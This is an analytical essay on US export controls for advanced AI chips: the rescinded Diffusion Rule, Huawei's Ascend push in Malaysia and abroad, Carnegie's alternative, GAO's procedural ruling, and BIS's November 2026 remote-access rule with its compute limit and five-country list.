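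Huawei has begun to look for foreign customers anyway. In June 2026 it was considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). On 30 November it opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers, who can rent computing power without buying chips, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026). It was also preparing to launch its AI chips in South Korea late in the year, according to *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026). The rule set no cap for South Korea, so a cap can't explain Huawei's interest in that market.

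### Malaysia in May 2025

Malaysia seemed to provide the case that opponents of the rule had been predicting. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to activate Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". The Taipei Times reported that she promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by the following year, along with a DeepSeek model. The system launched that day was much smaller, with one server containing eight Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs*. Skyvast, a private Malaysian company, ran the cloud service, and early adopters included the Prime Minister's Office.

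David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded the next day that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration was rescinding the Diffusion Rule "just in time". The same day, Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without explanation, and Huawei said it hadn't sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. On 21 May the trade ministry said in *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025) that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. In a later parliamentary reply reported by Bernama, the ministry said private companies chose their own AI technology.

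Huawei's statement is hard to reconcile with the launch, but it doesn't rule out a planned sale. A month earlier, Huawei's Malaysian branch had announced a memorandum with Skyvast to promote a national AI cloud using Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Washington had also just warned companies about using those chips, so the Malaysian government had a reason to distance itself whatever the original plan was.

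The case is weak evidence that the rule pushed Malaysia toward China. The rule was pending when the two companies signed their memorandum, so they may have expected a shortage. According to Newswav's *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition*, Teo mentioned dependence on foreign infrastructure and limited access to computing power, but she presented these as long-standing problems. Even if each Ascend chip had matched an H100, 3,000 of them would have equalled only 6 percent of Malaysia's default allocation. Skyvast could have bought that much computing power from Nvidia without a licence by placing small orders over two calendar years.

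In September 2026 Malaysia was again considering Huawei, this time for a government AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the government was leaning toward the Ascend 910C but had signed nothing. If the deal went ahead, Malaysia's government would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones.

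The Malaysian project is better evidence that Huawei can compete for a middle-tier government's business than it is evidence against the Diffusion Rule, because Washington had said sixteen months earlier that it would not enforce the caps. An opponent of the rule could say that it had permanently damaged Malaysia's trust in American suppliers, but the project's stated purpose was control over national data, a reason that would have existed without any caps.

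### Would buyers stay with China?

Smith based the third premise on the history of telecommunications. Western companies such as Ericsson and Nokia built the early equipment, but Huawei, with subsidies from the Chinese government, overtook them in much of the developing world. By 2020, U.S. officials were worried about the security of Huawei's 5G networks in other countries. Smith told the Senate that China was starting to repeat this strategy by offering developing countries subsidized chips and promising to build data centers. He said a country that standardized on China's AI platform would probably keep relying on it.

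The comparison with phone networks fits chips better than models. Replacing a phone network means replacing physical equipment across a country. A company that runs R1 on Nvidia servers can load another open model onto the same machines, though it may have to adapt its software and repeat its tests. R1's rapid spread suggests that many users switch models easily.

Changing chips is harder than changing models. Harithas lists the costs of moving data, retraining staff and rebuilding applications that depend on Nvidia's software. He expected them to make switching from American cloud companies to Huawei prohibitively expensive over time. So customers are most locked in to hardware, and China has little of it to export. They can switch more easily to Chinese models, which are China's strongest offering. The third premise would become stronger if Huawei could export chips in quantity and Chinese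 developers built their models to run best on them. DeepSeek's plans for its Huawei data center are a step toward this.

### Influence against diversion

Nobody in this debate used a common scale to compare the influence lost with the diversion prevented. Glueck argued that chips in American-run data centers posed little danger, because the cloud company owns them and knows where they are and what they are doing. A bank using them to detect money laundering, for example, couldn't divert them to China. This is persuasive about theft, but knowing a chip's location doesn't prevent a Chinese company from renting it through a front company.

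Harithas thought the answer depended partly on how soon very powerful AI would arrive. If Washington expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years, it might reasonably accept some resentment abroad to keep computing power at home. If it wanted lasting control over the technology other countries use, he thought the rule could undermine that goal. Even countries that did not want to join China might pool their resources and build a modest alternative to American systems. He proposed a "Tier 2A" with higher allocations for countries that had large AI investments at risk and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

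Microsoft proposed a simpler compromise, which was to keep the security standards and drop the caps. This would have reduced the risk of chips being diverted without limiting how many friendly countries could have. But it could also have let the largest clusters move outside the United States and its closest partners.

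## What the government decided, from May 2025 to November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. In the announcement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

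When BIS complained about second-tier status, it accepted part of the opponents' argument, that caps would reduce Washington's influence abroad. But it did not mention DeepSeek, and it did not claim that buyers would turn to Chinese technology, which was the part of the argument R1 was supposed to support. David Sacks made that claim a week later, in response to the Malaysian launch. Nothing in the announcement shows that R1 influenced the decision, and Nvidia and Oracle had been lobbying against the rule since before R1 came out.

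### The warnings of the same day

BIS also issued three pieces of guidance that day, all meant to keep American technology from helping China. One advised companies on how to avoid selling to smugglers. Another, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), warned them about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascends. General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing in goods they know are connected to an export violation. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably broken American controls when they developed or produced these chips, so anyone who used them risked a penalty.

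Commerce first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that it then published an updated press release, which refers only to "the risks" of using them. With either wording, the guidance suggests that officials took the threat of Chinese substitutes seriously. They tried to make the substitutes legally risky while dropping the caps that were expected to drive buyers toward them. The legal risk is a stronger deterrent for companies that do business with the United States than for a foreign government buying for its own offices.

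In the third document, according to Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, BIS cautioned that selling American chips to a data center might require a licence if the data center used them to train models for Chinese companies. The press release described this more broadly as a warning about "training and inference of Chinese AI models". Read literally, that phrase could have covered an Indian company running a downloaded copy of R1 on its own Nvidia servers, but the policy Miller Chevalier describes was about training for Chinese companies.

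The May 2025 warning could apply to a sale of chips to a data center, but not to the rental of their computing power. This was a large gap, and it existed because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, a position it repeated in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. BIS had agreed with supporters of tighter controls that Chinese companies get computing power through third countries, but not that worldwide licensing was the remedy.

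### Carnegie's middle position

Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment had proposed keeping the tiers and changing who was in them. Its paper *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) called repeal a reasonable short-term response to pressure from companies but predicted that smuggling would move from one region to another. Smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. Carnegie expected new controls in Southeast Asia to push smugglers on to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. It thought that after enough rounds of new controls, officials might return to something like the Diffusion Rule.

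Most of the changes Carnegie proposed would have loosened the rule. It wanted to move Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole European Union into the favored group, raise India's allocation, and tell other countries they could earn promotion. Carnegie also proposed dropping the 7 percent limit for cloud companies in any one country, while keeping the overall limit.

Carnegie proposed a stricter limit on small orders, cutting the amount a company could buy without a licence from about 1,700 H100s a year to 300, then doubling it each year for three years. In the first year, a smuggler would have needed seven front companies to assemble a cluster the size of V3's, instead of the two needed under the Diffusion Rule. But after the third doubling, the limit would have been 2,400 H100s, higher than the Diffusion Rule's.

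Carnegie's proposal addresses the complaints from Poland and Israel better than those from Brazil or Malaysia, which would have stayed in the middle tier with only a clearer way out. Its best argument is that abandoning a general framework and negotiating with each country instead would leave the State and Commerce Departments with dozens of deals and thousands of licensing decisions that they didn't have the staff to handle.

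### Eighteen months without enforcement

Announcing the Diffusion Rule's rescission did not repeal the rule. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found it still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later.

Meanwhile, BIS relaxed its controls on China itself. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse certain chip exports to China and replaced it with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the change to President Trump's decision to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The change is hard to reconcile with the premise that chips had become too valuable to let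 China have them. It also weakened the case for restricting exports to Malaysia or Brazil, since the main reason for those restrictions was to keep such chips from reaching China.

Some officials still supported requiring permits for chip exports worldwide. The government drafted a rule that would have done this, but the administration withdrew it in March 2026.

On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency has to send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject it through a fast procedure. Commerce argued that its press release was only the first step toward a rescission. GAO agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry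 and Security* (2026) that the rescission wasn't final, since Commerce had taken none of the steps a rescission requires. But it found that the order not to enforce was final, and that the order was itself a rule because it applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered and freed them from its requirements.

GAO's decision concerned procedure and did not bring the caps back. The way BIS had written the Diffusion Rule created a more practical problem. For the most important chips, BIS had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the new worldwide requirement in January 2025. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older one still applied.

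On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the rollback, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 license requirement still applied to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the subsidiaries were. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. BIS did not tell genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had. Neither the guidance nor the announcement a year earlier mentions DeepSeek.

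### What replaced the Diffusion Rule

BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The timing had much more to do with the Megaspeed affair than with R1. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before because of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. BIS (2026) then announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). BIS's summary of the rule again did not mention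 DeepSeek.

The new rule takes a narrower approach to the same problem:

| | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | everywhere, with exemptions by country, quantity and buyer | China and others on the pre-2025 lists, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Default national cap | about 50,000 H100s in a middle-tier country | none |
| American companies' data centers abroad | government validation and limits on location | exempt in the five added countries, with reporting |
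| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | conditions attached to some exemptions | licence above 12 million TPP, anywhere |
| Weights of closed models | licence above 10^26 operations | no control |

BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is an exception for chip manufacturing, and the other is worldwide American jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

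BIS chose the five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The exemption for companies with American headquarters follows Oracle and Microsoft's earlier argument that chips are safe in data centers run by American companies. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American company that rents enough computing power to a Chinese one still needs a licence. The requirement most affects local companies and governments that want to own their chips, which the old allocation would also have restricted most.

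### R1 under the new limit

The 12 million TPP limit equals about 760 H100s. If DeepSeek had rented V3's cluster of 2,048 comparable chips in Malaysia under the November rule, the data center would have needed a licence, because the cluster was almost three times the limit. The chips used for R1's reasoning stage, at about 8 million TPP in total, would have been under the limit.

Limiting the computing power a lab can use at one time also doesn't limit the total it can use over time. V3's final training run took just under two months, and would take about five on 760 chips if the smaller cluster were equally efficient. A Chinese lab willing to wait could therefore still train a model like V3 in a foreign data center without exceeding the limit, though it would struggle to keep up with competitors. The delay would be much longer for a newer model. Unemployment Labs' estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro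 is roughly seven or eight times the limit.

The obvious way around the limit is to rent from several data centers at once, so BIS counts "linked" data centers together, meaning facilities networked to share work and copy data as a single system. A lab could still rent from unconnected companies, which would help it run experiments and serve customers but not train one very large model. Morrison Foerster says the main points for companies to contest before comments close on 19 January 2027 are the limit and the way linked sites are added up.

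The control is also less than a ban, since BIS will review licence applications case by case and has exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable", which is understandable because BIS had told the industry for years that its rules did not cover remote access.

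### Five countries or everyone

BIS called the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls", almost the same phrase it had used for the Diffusion Rule's caps. The description fits the new control better, because the 2023 controls already applied to Chinese companies buying chips in other countries, and this one extends them to renting. It applies worldwide based on who uses the chips, so it can work without India or Poland accepting a national cap.

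The requirement's weakness is that someone has to find out who the user is. The requirement applies when a seller or data center has "knowledge" that a Chinese-headquartered company will get the computing power, and BIS expects them to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. A well-disguised front company can pass such a check. In the five listed countries, it would still need a licence to buy chips, unless it could also pass as American. In India, it would not need a licence, whereas BIS would have reviewed a large order there under the Diffusion Rule. Universal licensing was better at finding companies that nobody suspected yet, but it also meant reviewing many that had done nothing wrong.

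The list also resembles what Carnegie had warned about. It extends the controls to four Southeast Asian countries and one in Latin America, and the Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. BIS threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and "downgrading" of export status for countries that tolerate evasion. In 2025 the Commerce Department had objected to downgrading dozens of countries, but it now proposed to downgrade countries one at a time, in response to what they did. That is easier to defend to a friendly government, but it means acting after the chips have gone missing.

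The governments on the list responded cautiously. Singapore defended its status as a "trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with Washington (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared and would examine data centers more closely because it did not want to become a transit point to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia had announced that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether legally.

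None of these first statements included a threat to buy from Huawei instead. That is mild evidence against the prediction that licence requirements drive countries to China. But governments suspected of tolerating smuggling had good reason to sound cooperative, and buyers had not yet seen how many licences BIS would grant.

John Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Congress may still go further. The House has passed a bill that would put controls on remote access into law, and senators have proposed tracking chips and reviewing licences for sales to China. Data center companies were less sure about the rule. Serene Nah, who runs the American operator Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, pointed out the day after the announcement that it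 was "still an interim rule".
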